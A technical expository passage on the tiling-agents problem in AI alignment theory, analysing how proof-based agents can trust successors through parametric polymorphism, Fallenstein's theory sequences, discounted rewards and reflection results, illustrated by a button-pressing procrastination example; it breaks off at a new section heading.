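Fallenstein was not sure that the method would still work for agents that maximise expected utility. The game requires only safety, and a player can be safe by taking the winnings at once. The criterion in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper is likewise met if the agent does nothing. This is reasonable if the goal is to avoid harm, but an agent that never presses the button would also meet the criterion. The button problem therefore tests the method only if the goal requires a press.

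Suppose, for example, that the goal is for some agent to press the button within κ steps from now. If κ is 0, only a press at the present step counts. The agent presses by default, which achieves the goal for any κ. It waits only if it finds a proof in Tκ that waiting also achieves the goal.

Suppose first that κ is greater than 0 and that the agent waits. If its successor presses, the press comes one step from now, which is soon enough. If the successor waits, it does so because Tκ proves that waiting leads to a press within κ steps from that point. By the added axiom, the press comes within κ − 1 steps from that point, which is within κ steps from now. So Tκ proves that if κ is greater than 0, waiting achieves the goal.

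This familiar argument for delay is valid so far, but the agent must also consider the case in which κ is 0, where waiting fails. No other proof could avoid this problem, because Tκ proves only statements that are true whatever number κ names, and "waiting achieves the goal" is false when κ names 0. So the agent presses the button at once.

The method gives different results for the two kinds of goal because a small κ makes a safety goal easier and an eventual goal harder. Nothing bad can happen in 0 steps, so the first case of the proof is trivial for the agent in the game. The agent with the button can never complete its proof, because nobody can bring about a later press in 0 steps.

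The agent also presses at once when it would do better to wait. Suppose that pressing now is worth 0.5, because a machine connected to the button is still under repair, and that pressing at any later step is worth 1. Waiting one step is better, but the agent counts only what happens within κ steps. If κ is 0, waiting is worth nothing and pressing now is worth 0.5, so the agent can't prove that waiting is at least as good, and it presses. It would do so even if the only alternative were a timer that was certain to press at the next step. The agent with ZFC from the previous section could have approved the timer, which is a simple fixed rule, so in this case the unknown bound makes this agent do worse than the ZFC agent, which trusts nobody.

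If the goal leaves out κ and asks only that the button be pressed at some step, the agent can approve the timer. But the method then no longer helps it approve successors that reason, because any statement without κ that Tκ proves is already provable in PA. The agent therefore has the same difficulty as one that uses plain PA.

The designer could instead let the agent ignore small values of κ, for example by allowing it to wait if Tκ proves that waiting achieves the goal whenever κ is at least 3. This still doesn't allow any waiting if the successor is the same program. Such a proof would make the agent wait at every step, but for the proof to be correct when κ is 3, somebody would have to press the button within three steps.

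Waiting becomes possible if the limit goes down at each step. Suppose the first agent ignores values of κ below 3, the second ignores values below 2, the third ignores values below 1, and the fourth ignores none. If the second agent waits, it has a proof that covers every κ from 2 upwards. The axiom lowers κ by one, so the first agent can rely on that proof whenever its own κ is at least 3. The same reasoning works for the second and third agents. The fourth has to consider the case in which κ is 0, so it presses. The agents can wait up to three times, but only because the designer has put a known countdown back in.

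### What it would mean to believe in Tκ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had doubts about what it would mean for an agent to believe in Tκ. An agent that believes PA has beliefs about the natural numbers. An agent that believes Tκ also believes that its successor is safe for κ steps, but it's hard to say how long that is. If κ is really 1,000, this belief gives the agent no reason to expect safety after step 1,000, and the agent isn't told that the limit is 1,000. If κ is no particular number, "safe for κ steps" is more like an incomplete statement than a belief.

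People who have followed the proof of soundness know that whatever Tκ proves is true for every value of κ, so they can conclude that the agent is safe forever. But this conclusion relies on the soundness of Tκ, which Tκ itself cannot prove. The agent's designers therefore have a stronger reason to trust the agent than the agent has to trust its successor.

Fallenstein's first post uses a slightly different theory, which trusts the theory numbered κ in the series that starts with PA and does not refer to its own proofs. Fallenstein suggests making κ larger than any number one could name by adding the axioms κ > 1, κ > 2, κ > 3 and so on. The result is consistent, because any one proof uses only finitely many of these axioms and some ordinary number satisfies all of those. It is also much stronger, since it proves whatever any theory in the series proves. But no ordinary number satisfies all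 the axioms, so κ must be a nonstandard number. This would make it a poor basis for a deadline, because a press "within κ steps" might never come at any ordinary step.

### Later rules without κ

Some later proposals get a similar result without the extra symbol. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) uses plain PA and compares how soon two programs could lose. A program X accepts Y as its successor if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts itself, because X can't lose in fewer steps than X. The argument that X never loses is by induction on the number of steps. X is built so that it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, any successor X accepts can't lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps, and neither can its successor, and so on. The post presents the rule's relation to parametric polymorphism as uncertain, but both approaches show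 safety for any finite number of steps without specifying the number.

This rule does not get the button pressed. An agent that is still waiting after a million steps has not yet lost, because the button could still be pressed later. A successor that always waits therefore never loses at any finite step, so X can accept it under the rule.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes what must be proved about a successor. In Payor's version of the problem, a program is offered either chocolate, which it should accept, or another program, which it can accept as its successor. Every program in the chain should accept the chocolate. If a program accepts a successor only when it can prove that all later programs will take the chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting itself. Payor therefore calls a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it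 accepts is provably good. The program accepts exactly those successors it can prove are good, so it can prove, almost by definition, that it is good itself.

Payor's program still does not trust its own theory, and people must assume the theory is sound to conclude that the whole chain will take the chocolate. The rule is also sensitive to small changes. It rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although that successor is harmless if the theory is sound.

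The same definition fails when adapted to the button. Under the adapted definition, an agent is good if it presses the button or hands over to a successor that is provably good. An agent that always waits and hands over to itself is then good if and only if the theory proves that it is good. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves any sentence of this kind, so it proves that this agent is good even though it never presses the button.

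In Payor's original problem, the chain's failure is visible as soon as a program refuses the chocolate, but with the button no single moment reveals the failure. Payor considers the definition brittle and suggests that a better theory, drawing on parametric polymorphism, would itself track whether an agent's trust in its successors is well-founded.

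## Discounted rewards: a goal whose failure would show in finite time

If an agent never presses the button, its failure can't be observed at any finite time. With discounted rewards, an agent that waits loses a reward it can't fully make up later, and a finite calculation can show the loss. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent approve an endless chain of reasoning successors without a countdown. They rely on a sequence of theories from Fallenstein's joint work with Paul Christiano, which Fallenstein wrote up after a MIRI workshop in December 2013.

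### Theories that count upwards

Unlike the countdown from T7 to ZFC, Fallenstein's sequence starts at T(0) and goes up. T(n) has the axioms of PA and one more:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T(n+1) is consistent.

For any particular n, a finite calculation in PA settles whether n codes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no number does. T(1,000) can therefore prove the condition in its extra axiom and conclude that T(1,001) is consistent. An agent can use T(0), its successor can use T(1), and so on, without running out of theories.

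T(0) refers to T(1), which refers to T(2), and so on, so the definition looks circular. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that such definitions determine a sequence. Gödel's technique for making sentences refer to themselves can define all the theories at once. Löb's theorem then shows that any two sequences that provably fit the definition prove the same theorems.

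This uniqueness also explains why the extra axiom needs its condition. If T(n) simply added "T(n+1) is consistent" to PA, a sequence of inconsistent theories would fit the definition, because PA becomes inconsistent if we add the claim that an inconsistent theory is consistent. By uniqueness, no other sequence would fit. The condition blocks this argument because PA cannot rule out that some n codes a contradiction in ZFC. For such an n, the extra axiom would add nothing, so T(n) would just be PA.

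### Why the theories are consistent and sound

Fallenstein's consistency proof begins by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Some number is then the smallest that codes a proof of a contradiction. Say it is 3. The theories then look like this:

- T(3) proves exactly what PA proves, because the condition in its extra axiom is false and PA can check that it is.
- T(2) amounts to PA plus "PA is consistent".
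- T(1) amounts to PA plus "T(2) is consistent".
- T(0) amounts to PA plus "T(1) is consistent".

ZFC proves that every theory in such a finite tower is consistent, whatever the tower's height. This reasoning can all take place inside ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T(0) is consistent" and, equivalently, "if T(0) is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

Suppose that T(0) really is inconsistent. Then some finite proof in T(0) ends in a contradiction, so ZFC proves that T(0) is inconsistent. ZFC then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Therefore, if ZFC is consistent, so is T(0).

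We can show that the other theories are consistent one at a time. If T(1) were inconsistent, T(0) could prove that it was. But T(0) also proves that T(1) is consistent, so T(0) would be inconsistent. The same argument shows that T(2) is consistent if T(1) is, and so on up the sequence.

The theories are also sound. The extra axiom of T(n) is true because T(n+1) is consistent, and the axioms of PA are true, so everything T(n) proves is true.

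The sequence resembles the countdown from the unnamed number κ, with the code of the first contradiction in ZFC in place of κ. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such number and the countdown never ends. The construction depends on PA being unable to prove that there is no such number. PA can confirm for each particular n that T(n) proves the next theory consistent, but it can't prove that every T(n) does. Fallenstein notes that if it could, T(0) would be inconsistent. Each agent in the chain therefore has to check this for its own n.

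Fallenstein points out that essentially the same trick works without mentioning ZFC if the extra axiom refers to contradictions in T(0) instead. If T(0) were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to one of the theories in a tower that starts with PA, where each later theory adds the statement that the previous one is consistent. Anyone who believes that every theory in the tower is consistent can therefore accept the whole sequence.

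Logicians already knew that such sequences exist. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) credits the result to Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, who answered a question from Gaifman. It adds that no computable sequence of this kind lets PA prove the general statement, so the limitation is not specific to Fallenstein's version. The known examples generally rely on self-reference or other special tricks. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering* (2026) identifies a restricted class of theories in which no such infinite descending sequence can occur.

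### What an agent can conclude from consistency

T(n) can prove that a consistent theory proves no false Π1 statement, so it can prove that every Π1 statement provable in T(n+1) is true. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, note that a theory's consistency is equivalent to the truth of its Π1 theorems, and that even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove this equivalence.

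This is enough for safety goals. To approve a successor, an agent needs to trust statements such as "if the successor takes this action, the world is never destroyed". Such a statement is Π1 if the goal is Π1 and a finite calculation can settle whether the successor takes the action. An agent that uses T(0) can therefore approve one that uses T(1), which can approve one that uses T(2), and so on forever.

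The agents do lose some theorems, since T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent and T(n+1) does not. But the loss is limited if we measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, as logicians do. This ordinal never rises along the sequence, because T(n) proves everything that T(n+1) proves. It can fall only finitely many times, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have PA's ordinal but had not had time to check.

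Trust in eventual goals does not follow from consistency. Suppose T(n) could prove that T(n+1) proves only true Σ1 statements, the kind that say something happens at some step. We can derive a contradiction:

1. T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent.
2. "T(n+1) is inconsistent" is a Σ1 statement, since it says that some number codes a proof of a contradiction. By step 1 it is false, so T(n) could prove that T(n+1) does not prove it.
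3. T(n+1) would then remain consistent if we added the axiom "T(n+1) is consistent".
4. The enlarged theory proves everything T(n) proves, because the new axiom implies the extra axiom of T(n).
5. So T(n) would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

An agent that uses T(n) therefore can't rely on its successor's proof that someone will eventually press the button. Other endless sequences allow somewhat more trust, but Pakhomov and Walsh prove that no computable sequence extends that trust to Π3 statements, which have the form "for all, for some, for all".

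### Comparing two discounted sums

An agent with the undiscounted button has an eventual goal, so Fallenstein and Soares change the goal. Each action now has an expected reward between 0 and 1 at every future step, instead of the single expected utility it had in their earlier model. The agent discounts these rewards and adds them up.

Write A for the discounted total that follows from the suggested action, and D for the total that follows from the default action. The suggester now has to prove this target theorem:

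A ≥ D

Each side is an infinite sum, so no finite calculation works it out term by term. To get a Π1 statement, Fallenstein and Soares replace the comparison with infinitely many finite ones. Let A(M) be the part of A up to and including step M, and let D(N) be the part of D up to and including step N. Let R(M) be the combined weight of all steps after M. The new statement is:

For all M and N, A(M) + R(M) ≥ D(N)

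The left side sets the suggested action's reward to 1, the highest possible, at every step after M. The right side sets the default action's reward to 0 at every step after N.

If A ≥ D, then every finite comparison holds. No reward exceeds 1, so A(M) + R(M) is at least A. No reward is negative, so D(N) is at most D.

The other direction needs the weights to have a finite sum, so that R(M) shrinks towards zero as M grows. Suppose every finite comparison holds. As M and N grow, A(M) + R(M) approaches A and D(N) approaches D. If A were smaller than D by 0.01, we could choose M and N large enough to bring each side within 0.004 of its limit. The left side would then be smaller than the right, so that comparison would fail. The same argument rules out any other gap, so A ≥ D.

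If a finite calculation can settle each comparison, the target theorem is equivalent to a Π1 statement, so if it were false, it would fail at some particular M and N. T(n) therefore trusts T(n+1)'s proofs that one action is at least as good as another.

Research on program verification also connects discounting with finite evidence. In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) consider rules that assign a value to every infinite history. They call a rule safe if any false claim that a history is worth at least a given amount can be refuted from some finite part of that history, and co-safe if the same holds for false claims that it is worth at most a given amount. For values such as ordinary numbers, they prove that a rule has both properties exactly when it is discounting, meaning that after enough steps the rest of the history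 can change the value only by an arbitrarily small amount. The target theorem needs both properties, because refuting A ≥ D requires an upper limit on A and a lower limit on D.

### The button with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8

Let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the step where it presses the button and at every later step, and nothing before that. Pressing now is worth 1. Waiting one step and then pressing is worth 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + ... = 1/2.

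Suppose the suggester proposes waiting. The verifier requires a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing, which implies all the finite comparisons. Take the one that cuts off the waiting side after its first term and the pressing side after its second:

- Waiting earns 0 at the first step, and the remaining weights add up to 1/2. The left side is 0 + 1/2 = 1/2.
- Pressing earns 1 at each of the first two steps. The right side is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

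Since 1/2 is less than 3/4, the claim that waiting is as good as pressing is false. This holds whatever the successor does, because the calculation already assumes the best possible rewards after the first step. A consistent theory that can prove this arithmetic won't prove that waiting is as good, so the verifier rejects every suggestion to wait and the agent presses at once.

With weaker discounting, the refutation takes longer. If each weight is 0.9 times the one before, and we still cut off the waiting side after its first term, we need 22 terms of the pressing side. With a factor of 0.99 we need 459, and with 0.999 we need 6,905. The number of terms is finite for every factor below 1, but it grows without limit as the factor approaches 1.

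### When waiting is the better choice

Discounting alone resolves that example, but the sequence of theories matters when an agent has a good reason to wait and has to rely on a successor that reasons.

Suppose the machine connected to the button needs one more step of repair. If the agent presses now, it receives only 0.4 at each step, for a total of 0.4. If it waits, pressing at the next step or later brings 1 at each step from then on. Waiting one step and then pressing is worth 1/2. The agent uses T(0), its successor uses T(1), and both press by default. The agent can reason as follows in T(0):

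1. According to its code, the successor either presses or takes an action that T(1) proves to be at least as good as pressing.
2. If it presses, the total is 1/2.
3. If it takes another action, T(1) has proved a comparison of discounted sums, which is equivalent to a Π1 statement. T(0) trusts T(1) for such statements, so the action really is at least as good as pressing, and the total is again at least 1/2.
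4. Since 1/2 is more than 0.4, waiting is at least as good as pressing now.

So the agent can wait for the repair. At the next step, the successor values pressing at 1 and waiting at no more than 1/2, so it presses. The agent with the unnamed bound κ would have pressed immediately in a similar case.

The agent and its successor both use the weights 1/2, 1/4 and so on, but the successor starts counting one step later. The agent therefore counts each of the successor's totals at half its value, which does not change how the actions rank. If the ratio between weights changed over time, the successor would have to use the agent's remaining weights. Otherwise it might prove a comparison that was true under its own weights but false under the agent's.

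Discounting also limits how long the chain can wait. Pressing after k steps of waiting is worth at most (1/2)^k. T(0) is sound, so if it proves that waiting is worth at least 0.4, a successor will press early enough to earn that much, which means after at most one step. If pressing now were worth 0.001, the agents could wait at most nine steps. This limit depends on the rewards, unlike the limit in the countdown from T7, which was unrelated to the task. But the designer still has to choose the weights, and weights that favour early rewards misrepresent a goal for which timing makes no difference.

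Fallenstein and Soares do not work through such a case. They state that their method leads to a result like their general proof for approving successors, but they omit the full details for lack of space.

### What the result needs

Fallenstein and Soares assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without an upper bound, the steps after M could be worth more than R(M), and the left side of the comparison might no longer be an overestimate. Suppose the reward per step doubled with each step the agent delayed pressing. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the growth would cancel the discounting. Pressing would be worth 1 whenever it happened, and the agent would again have no reason to press at any particular step.

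The expected rewards must also be computable. The reward at step 100 may depend on what a hundred successors do, so a program must be able to compute their behaviour and the environment's response. The agent doesn't have to run this program in advance, but each comparison is a finite calculation only if the program exists.

The rewards and weights are rational numbers, meaning ratios of whole numbers, so that a program can compare two finite sums exactly. If the program had only increasingly accurate approximations of two real numbers, the approximations might agree to a million decimal places without showing which number was larger.

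Finally, the sum of the weights must be a rational number that the agent can compute. R(M) covers infinitely many steps, but if all the weights add up to c, the agent can find R(M) by subtracting the finitely many weights up to step M from c. The sum can be finite without being computable. This happens, for example, if program number p in a list of programs contributes a weight of 1/2 to the power p at the step where it halts, and nothing if it never halts. These weights add up to at most 1, but a program that could compute the exact total could also tell which programs halt, which no program can do in general.

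A finite horizon is the simplest way to meet the last condition. If only the first ten steps have any weight, R(M) is 0 from the tenth step onwards, so a single comparison of two finite sums is enough.

### When the weights have no finite sum

Suppose every step has a weight of 1. However large M is, infinitely many steps remain, so R(M) is infinite. The condition A(M) + R(M) ≥ D(N) then holds for every action, including one that leads to nobody ever pressing the button. An agent that used these finite comparisons as its test would therefore accept any action. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have the same problem.

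Leaving out R(M) does not help. The condition would then be that A(M) ≥ D(N) for all M and N, and even pressing now would fail it when compared with itself. Pressing now has earned 1 by the first step and 2 by the second, so the inequality is false when M is the first step and N is the second.

A more sensible condition is that for every N there is some M for which A(M) ≥ D(N), so the suggested action's total eventually matches or exceeds any total that the default action reaches. Pressing one step late meets this condition because its total always catches up one step later, while never pressing doesn't meet it because its total stays at 0.

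However, this condition is not Π1, because at any point the suggested action might still catch up later. Boker and colleagues give an example of the same difficulty. A history is an endless string of a's and b's, and its value is the position of the first b, or 0 if no b ever appears. If a means waiting and b means pressing, an agent that waits forever earns 0. But after any finite number of waits, the agent could still earn an arbitrarily large value, so no finite part of a history refutes the claim that the agent will earn at least 1.

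In the original button story, the claim that waiting is as good as pressing reduces to "some agent presses the button at some step", and T(n) does not trust T(n+1) on statements of that kind.

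## Why endless chains of full trust are unsound

Fallenstein's theories don't trust one another enough to handle the undiscounted button. An obvious remedy is an endless sequence of theories in which each trusts the next for every statement. An agent could then approve a successor whatever the agent's goal was, and would never run out of theories. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already looked for such a sequence in their 2013 paper, before Fallenstein settled for weaker trust.

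### The naive chain

Full trust in a theory T means having the axiom "if T proves B, then B" for every statement B. Let N(0) be PA plus full trust in N(1), N(1) be PA plus full trust in N(2), and so on without end. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such a sequence a waterfall. No theory in it is defined to include full trust in itself, so Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply.

Stiennon derives a contradiction from the result that a definition like the naive chain's fits only one sequence. A sequence with the same theory in every position, PA plus full trust in itself, fits the definition because each copy trusts the next. No other sequence fits, so every N(n) is equivalent to this self-trusting theory, which is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

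A more direct argument shows where the contradiction comes from. Let C be the claim that every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

1. Suppose PA proves C. Each N(n) contains PA, so it proves that N(n+1) is inconsistent.
2. N(n) also trusts N(n+1), so it proves that N(n+1) is consistent.
3. N(n) therefore contradicts itself. This holds for every n, so C is true.
4. PA can carry out the first three steps itself, so it proves "if PA proves C, then C".
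5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. Everything PA proves is true, so every theory in the chain really is inconsistent.

### Herreshoff's repair

Step 4 works only because PA can prove that every theory in the chain trusts the next. Marcello Herreshoff's repair makes this unprovable. Apart from details of coding, the repaired theory H(n) has the axioms of PA and, for every statement B, this one:

If n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and H(n+1) proves B, then B.

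ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. Fallenstein later used the same kind of condition for the sequence that trusts only Π1 statements. Here too, if ZF is consistent, PA can prove that the condition holds for each n but not for all n at once. So each H(n) fully trusts H(n+1), but PA cannot prove that every H(n) does.

The consistency proof is also almost the same as for Fallenstein's sequence, except that each theory in the finite tower fully trusts the next one instead of only proving it consistent. Łełyk and Walsh credit Albert Visser with a very similar chain from 1988.

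However, every theory in the repaired chain proves that ZF contains a contradiction. Let D be the claim that they all prove this, and suppose that PA proves D. Then H(n) proves that H(n+1) proves that ZF contains a contradiction. There are two cases, and H(n) can deal with both:

- If n codes a contradiction in ZF, then ZF contains one.
- If n does not, the extra axiom applies. Whatever H(n+1) proves is then true, so again ZF contains a contradiction.

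So for every n, H(n) proves that ZF is inconsistent. We can formalize this reasoning in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves D, then D". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves D.

The two cases have the same form as the argument for leaving the button until later. Either the event happens at this step, or the successor has a proof that it will happen at a later one. But if ZF is consistent, the event never happens.

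H(0) also proves that the line of successors will end. It proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, and that the theory with that number is just PA. An agent using PA could not justify another successor in this way. In reality, no such number exists and the line can continue forever.

This mistake could make the agent fail at its goal. Suppose someone offers the agent a machine that searches all proofs in ZF and presses the button if it finds a contradiction. An agent that uses H(0) can prove that the machine will eventually press the button, so it can leave the task to the machine, which never presses it. With a safety goal, the agent would not be misled, because H(0) is consistent.

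### Proving the theorem with the button

Fallenstein notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories are consistent but unsound. Any infinite series of theories that extend PA and each prove the next one sound has the same problem. Yudkowsky states a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which he calls the Procrastination Theorem, that all the theories in such a series have only nonstandard models. The ordinary natural numbers are therefore not a model of any of them, so each theory proves something false about those numbers.

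We can prove it by turning the button into a statement of arithmetic. Let S(0), S(1), S(2) and so on be an endless sequence of theories that contain PA, each of which trusts the next for all statements. Some formula of arithmetic has to define the sequence, so that the theories can refer to one another. If a program can list the theories, there is such a formula. Now imagine one agent for each theory, all following this rule:

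Agent n waits if S(n) proves that some later agent presses. Otherwise it presses.

The rule mentions pressing, which the rule itself defines, but Gödel's technique for self-reference allows this. The first four steps of the proof take place inside S(n):

1. Agent n+1 either presses or waits.
2. If it presses, some agent later than n presses.
3. If it waits, then S(n+1) proves that some agent later than n+1 presses. S(n) trusts S(n+1), so this is true, and again some agent later than n presses.
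4. Either way, some agent later than n presses.

So S(n) proves that some later agent presses, and agent n therefore waits, as the rule requires. This is true for every n, so no agent ever presses. Every theory in the sequence therefore proves a false statement.

The theories may still be consistent, but they are not ω-consistent. S(0) proves that some agent presses the button, but for each particular agent, S(0) also proves that the agent waits, because S(0) can verify that agent's proof. In the models of S(0), the agent that presses has a nonstandard number.

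Starting further along the sequence doesn't help, because the proof applies to S(1,000) as much as to S(0). The agents also can't avoid the problem by all using S(0), even though it proves everything the later theories prove, because they would then face the Löbian obstacle.

The proof needs much less than full trust. If a program can list the theories, it is enough for each theory to trust the next for Σ2 statements, because step 3 uses trust only for the statement "Some later agent presses". To see that this statement is Σ2, start with "S(n) proves B", which is Σ1 because it means that a proof exists. "Agent n presses" means that no proof of a certain kind exists, so it is Π1. "Some later agent presses" then has the form "for some k, for all proofs", which is Σ2.

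### How much trust can continue forever

Logicians reached the same limit while studying how theories compare in strength. They call a theory n-consistent if it remains consistent when we add any true Πn statement to it. Łełyk and Walsh note that a theory is n-consistent exactly when all the Σn statements it proves are true, and also exactly when all the Π(n+1) statements it proves are true.

The case n = 1 shows why the first equivalence is plausible. If a theory proves a false statement of the form "some number has this property", then "no number has this property" is a true Π1 statement that contradicts it, so the theory is not 1-consistent. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is not 1-consistent for this reason.

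For sequences that a program can list, the known results are as follows:

| Each theory trusts the next for | Equivalent property | Can the chain be endless if every theory has this property? |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 statements | Consistency | Yes |
| Σ1 and Π2 statements | 1-consistency | Yes |
| Σ2 and Π3 statements | 2-consistency | No |
| All statements of arithmetic | Soundness for arithmetic | No |

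The first row is the result of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, in which the theories are sound as well as consistent. The second and third rows come from Pakhomov and Walsh, and the last is the theorem in Yudkowsky's note.

The button argument also proves the result in the third row. Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem is that the theories in such a chain cannot all be 2-consistent. The button argument shows that none of them is 2-consistent, because each proves a false Σ2 statement about the button.

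Łełyk and Walsh extend the theorem. Their proof adds to a weak theory of arithmetic the claim E that an endless chain of the forbidden kind exists. In the enlarged theory, we can show that the first theory in that chain is consistent with all the relevant truths about the rest of the chain, and that it proves the second theory has the required property. So the first theory is consistent with the claim that the chain starting from the second theory is also of the forbidden kind, which implies E. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so E is false. The proof resembles a handover between agents, because removing the first theory from an endless chain leaves a chain of the same kind, just as an agent that waits leaves its successor with the same choice.

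Pakhomov and Walsh rule out every endless chain for a still stronger kind of trust, whether or not a program can list the chain. In such a chain, each theory proves that the next proves only true Π11 statements, which say that all sets of numbers have some property that arithmetic can express. The theories must extend ACA0, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers, and must in fact prove only true Π11 statements. Pakhomov and Walsh can then give each theory an ordinal, its reflection rank, which falls at every step of a chain. The theory itself fixes this starting point, whereas the designer chose it in the earlier countdown through the ordinals. For sufficiently strong theories, the rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal.

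Although the button rule refers to itself, *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (Walsh, 2021) gives evidence, for Π11 statements, that self-reference alone does not cause the trouble. The paper uses ordinals to prove a similar result without any self-referential sentence or Gödel's second theorem. It also covers some theories whose axioms no program can list.

In practice, endless chains are the ones that depend on self-reference. Walsh writes in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) that natural theories, the ones mathematicians actually use, seem to be well-ordered by consistency strength, apart from ties. He quotes S. Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann, who call a closely related pattern "one of the great mysteries of the foundations of mathematics". Nobody can yet prove the general claim, because "natural theory" has no precise definition. If the pattern holds, agents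 that step down through familiar theories will run out of them, so an endless chain needs specially built theories even for safety goals.

### Chains that no program can list

Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether the conclusion of the theorem about 2-consistency could fail for a more complicated sequence. In December 2025, Łełyk and Walsh answered that it can, depending on how complicated the sequence is and how a formula describes it.

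A formula can define an endless chain of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next 2-consistent, but how complex the formula must be depends on how it describes the theories. If it defines which statements are axioms of theory n, no Σ1 formula works, but some Π1 formula does. If it instead picks out a program that lists the axioms of theory n, and each theory must prove that whatever program the formula picks out for the next step lists a 2-consistent theory, no Σ2 formula works, but some Π2 formula does.

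Their construction resembles Herreshoff's, but it involves a check for false theorems instead of contradictions. Roughly, theory n trusts theory n+1 if every Σ2 statement that has a proof numbered up to n in a certain stronger theory is true. The stronger theory is 2-consistent, so this condition always holds. But no program can check it in general, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Σ2 statement is true.

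The button proof helps explain why the extra complexity allows a chain. If the definition of the axioms is Π1, then "S(n) proves B" becomes a Σ2 statement: there is a proof, and everything it uses as an axiom meets the Π1 condition. "Agent n presses" is then Π2, and "some later agent presses" is Σ3. The theories trust one another only for Σ2 statements, so step 3 of the proof fails. If they trusted one another for all statements, step 3 would work however complicated the formula was, so added complexity does not avoid the theorem in Yudkowsky's note.

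This escape is of little use to agents that are programs. Each agent has to install a successor with a particular theory. If the agents and their world are computable, a program could simulate their history and list those theories in order, so Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem would apply to the sequence.

### Where the button goal falls

None of these logicians discusses agents or buttons, so we have to work out from the agents' code which row of the table applies. That depends on what an agent does before it presses the button.

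The agents in the proof of the theorem press only if no proof of any length exists. Their goal is Σ2, and Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem shows that no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories that trust one another for all Σ2 goals. But these agents could not exist as ordinary programs, because an agent would have to search forever to confirm that no proof exists before it could press.

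The goal that the lamp come on at some point and then stay on forever is also Σ2. It remains Σ2 even if every agent decides quickly, because the complexity comes from the goal itself. The theorem therefore also rules out a chain with enough trust for all goals of that form.

A practical agent stops searching at some limit, as Fallenstein and Soares's agent with the button did in the version described earlier. A finite calculation then determines whether the agent presses the button at a given step, so the statement "some agent presses at some step" is Σ1. Endless chains of trust do exist for Σ1 statements, and Pakhomov and Walsh's theories prove no false Σ1 statements. The theorems therefore do not rule out an endless chain of agents that correctly rely on one another to press the button.

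With such a chain, at least one agent would press the button, because the first agent presses unless it finds a proof that a later agent will, and any proof it finds is correct. We can see that this does not contradict the button argument by following that argument for agents with limited searches.

Suppose agent n checks all proofs of up to 2^n symbols. The theories can prove that this search ends. The four steps inside S(n) still work, and they now require trust only for Σ1 statements. So every S(n) proves that some later agent presses. These theorems are true, so some agent, say agent k, presses. By its rule, agent k presses only if it has found no proof that a later agent will press. But S(k) contains such a proof, so every such proof must be longer than 2^k symbols, which is too long for agent k's search to find.

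Raising the limit does not change this, provided the theories can prove that the search always ends. The argument can also start from any later theory, so infinitely many agents along the chain would press. For each of these agents, the proof that the next theory is trustworthy must be too long to find, since otherwise the agent could add a few lines to prove that waiting is harmless.

Herreshoff's chain behaves differently because its proofs of trust are easy to find. H(n) only has to check that the single number n does not code a contradiction in ZF. If the limits are generous enough, every agent finds the argument for waiting and no agent presses the button. This is possible because the theories are not 1-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh note that Visser's theories are not 1-consistent either.

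A result about computable functions helps to explain how a 1-consistent chain can need such long proofs. For every theory of the relevant kind, there is a computable function that grows too fast for the theory to prove that the function has a value for every input. Walsh's paper on ordinal analysis describes a folklore result that "this function always has a value" is equivalent to the theory's 1-consistency, meaning the truth of all the Π2 statements that the theory proves. So each S(n) can prove that a certain function always has a value, but S(n+1) cannot. The agents lose some of this ability at every step, without end. In Fallenstein's sequence, by contrast, the proof-theoretic ordinal eventually stops falling.

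A limited search can act as an unintended deadline. This is useful with the button, because the agent presses it by default. But if the agent that operates the gates of a dam needs the same trust to approve a successor, the limit could at some step prevent it from finding the justification for a harmless one. None of the papers by Pakhomov, Walsh and Łełyk settles whether a chain of 1-consistent theories could be arranged so that agents with limited searches rarely meet this problem, or how long those agents would put off pressing the button.

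## Probabilistic beliefs and reflective oracles

The agents so far could wait only if they had a proof that the button would be pressed later. An agent could instead wait because it considered a later press very likely. Paul Christiano and researchers at MIRI found two ways to give an agent consistent beliefs about its own beliefs, first with a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences and later with a device called a reflective oracle. An agent with either one can still put off pressing the button forever.

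### Knowing a probability almost exactly

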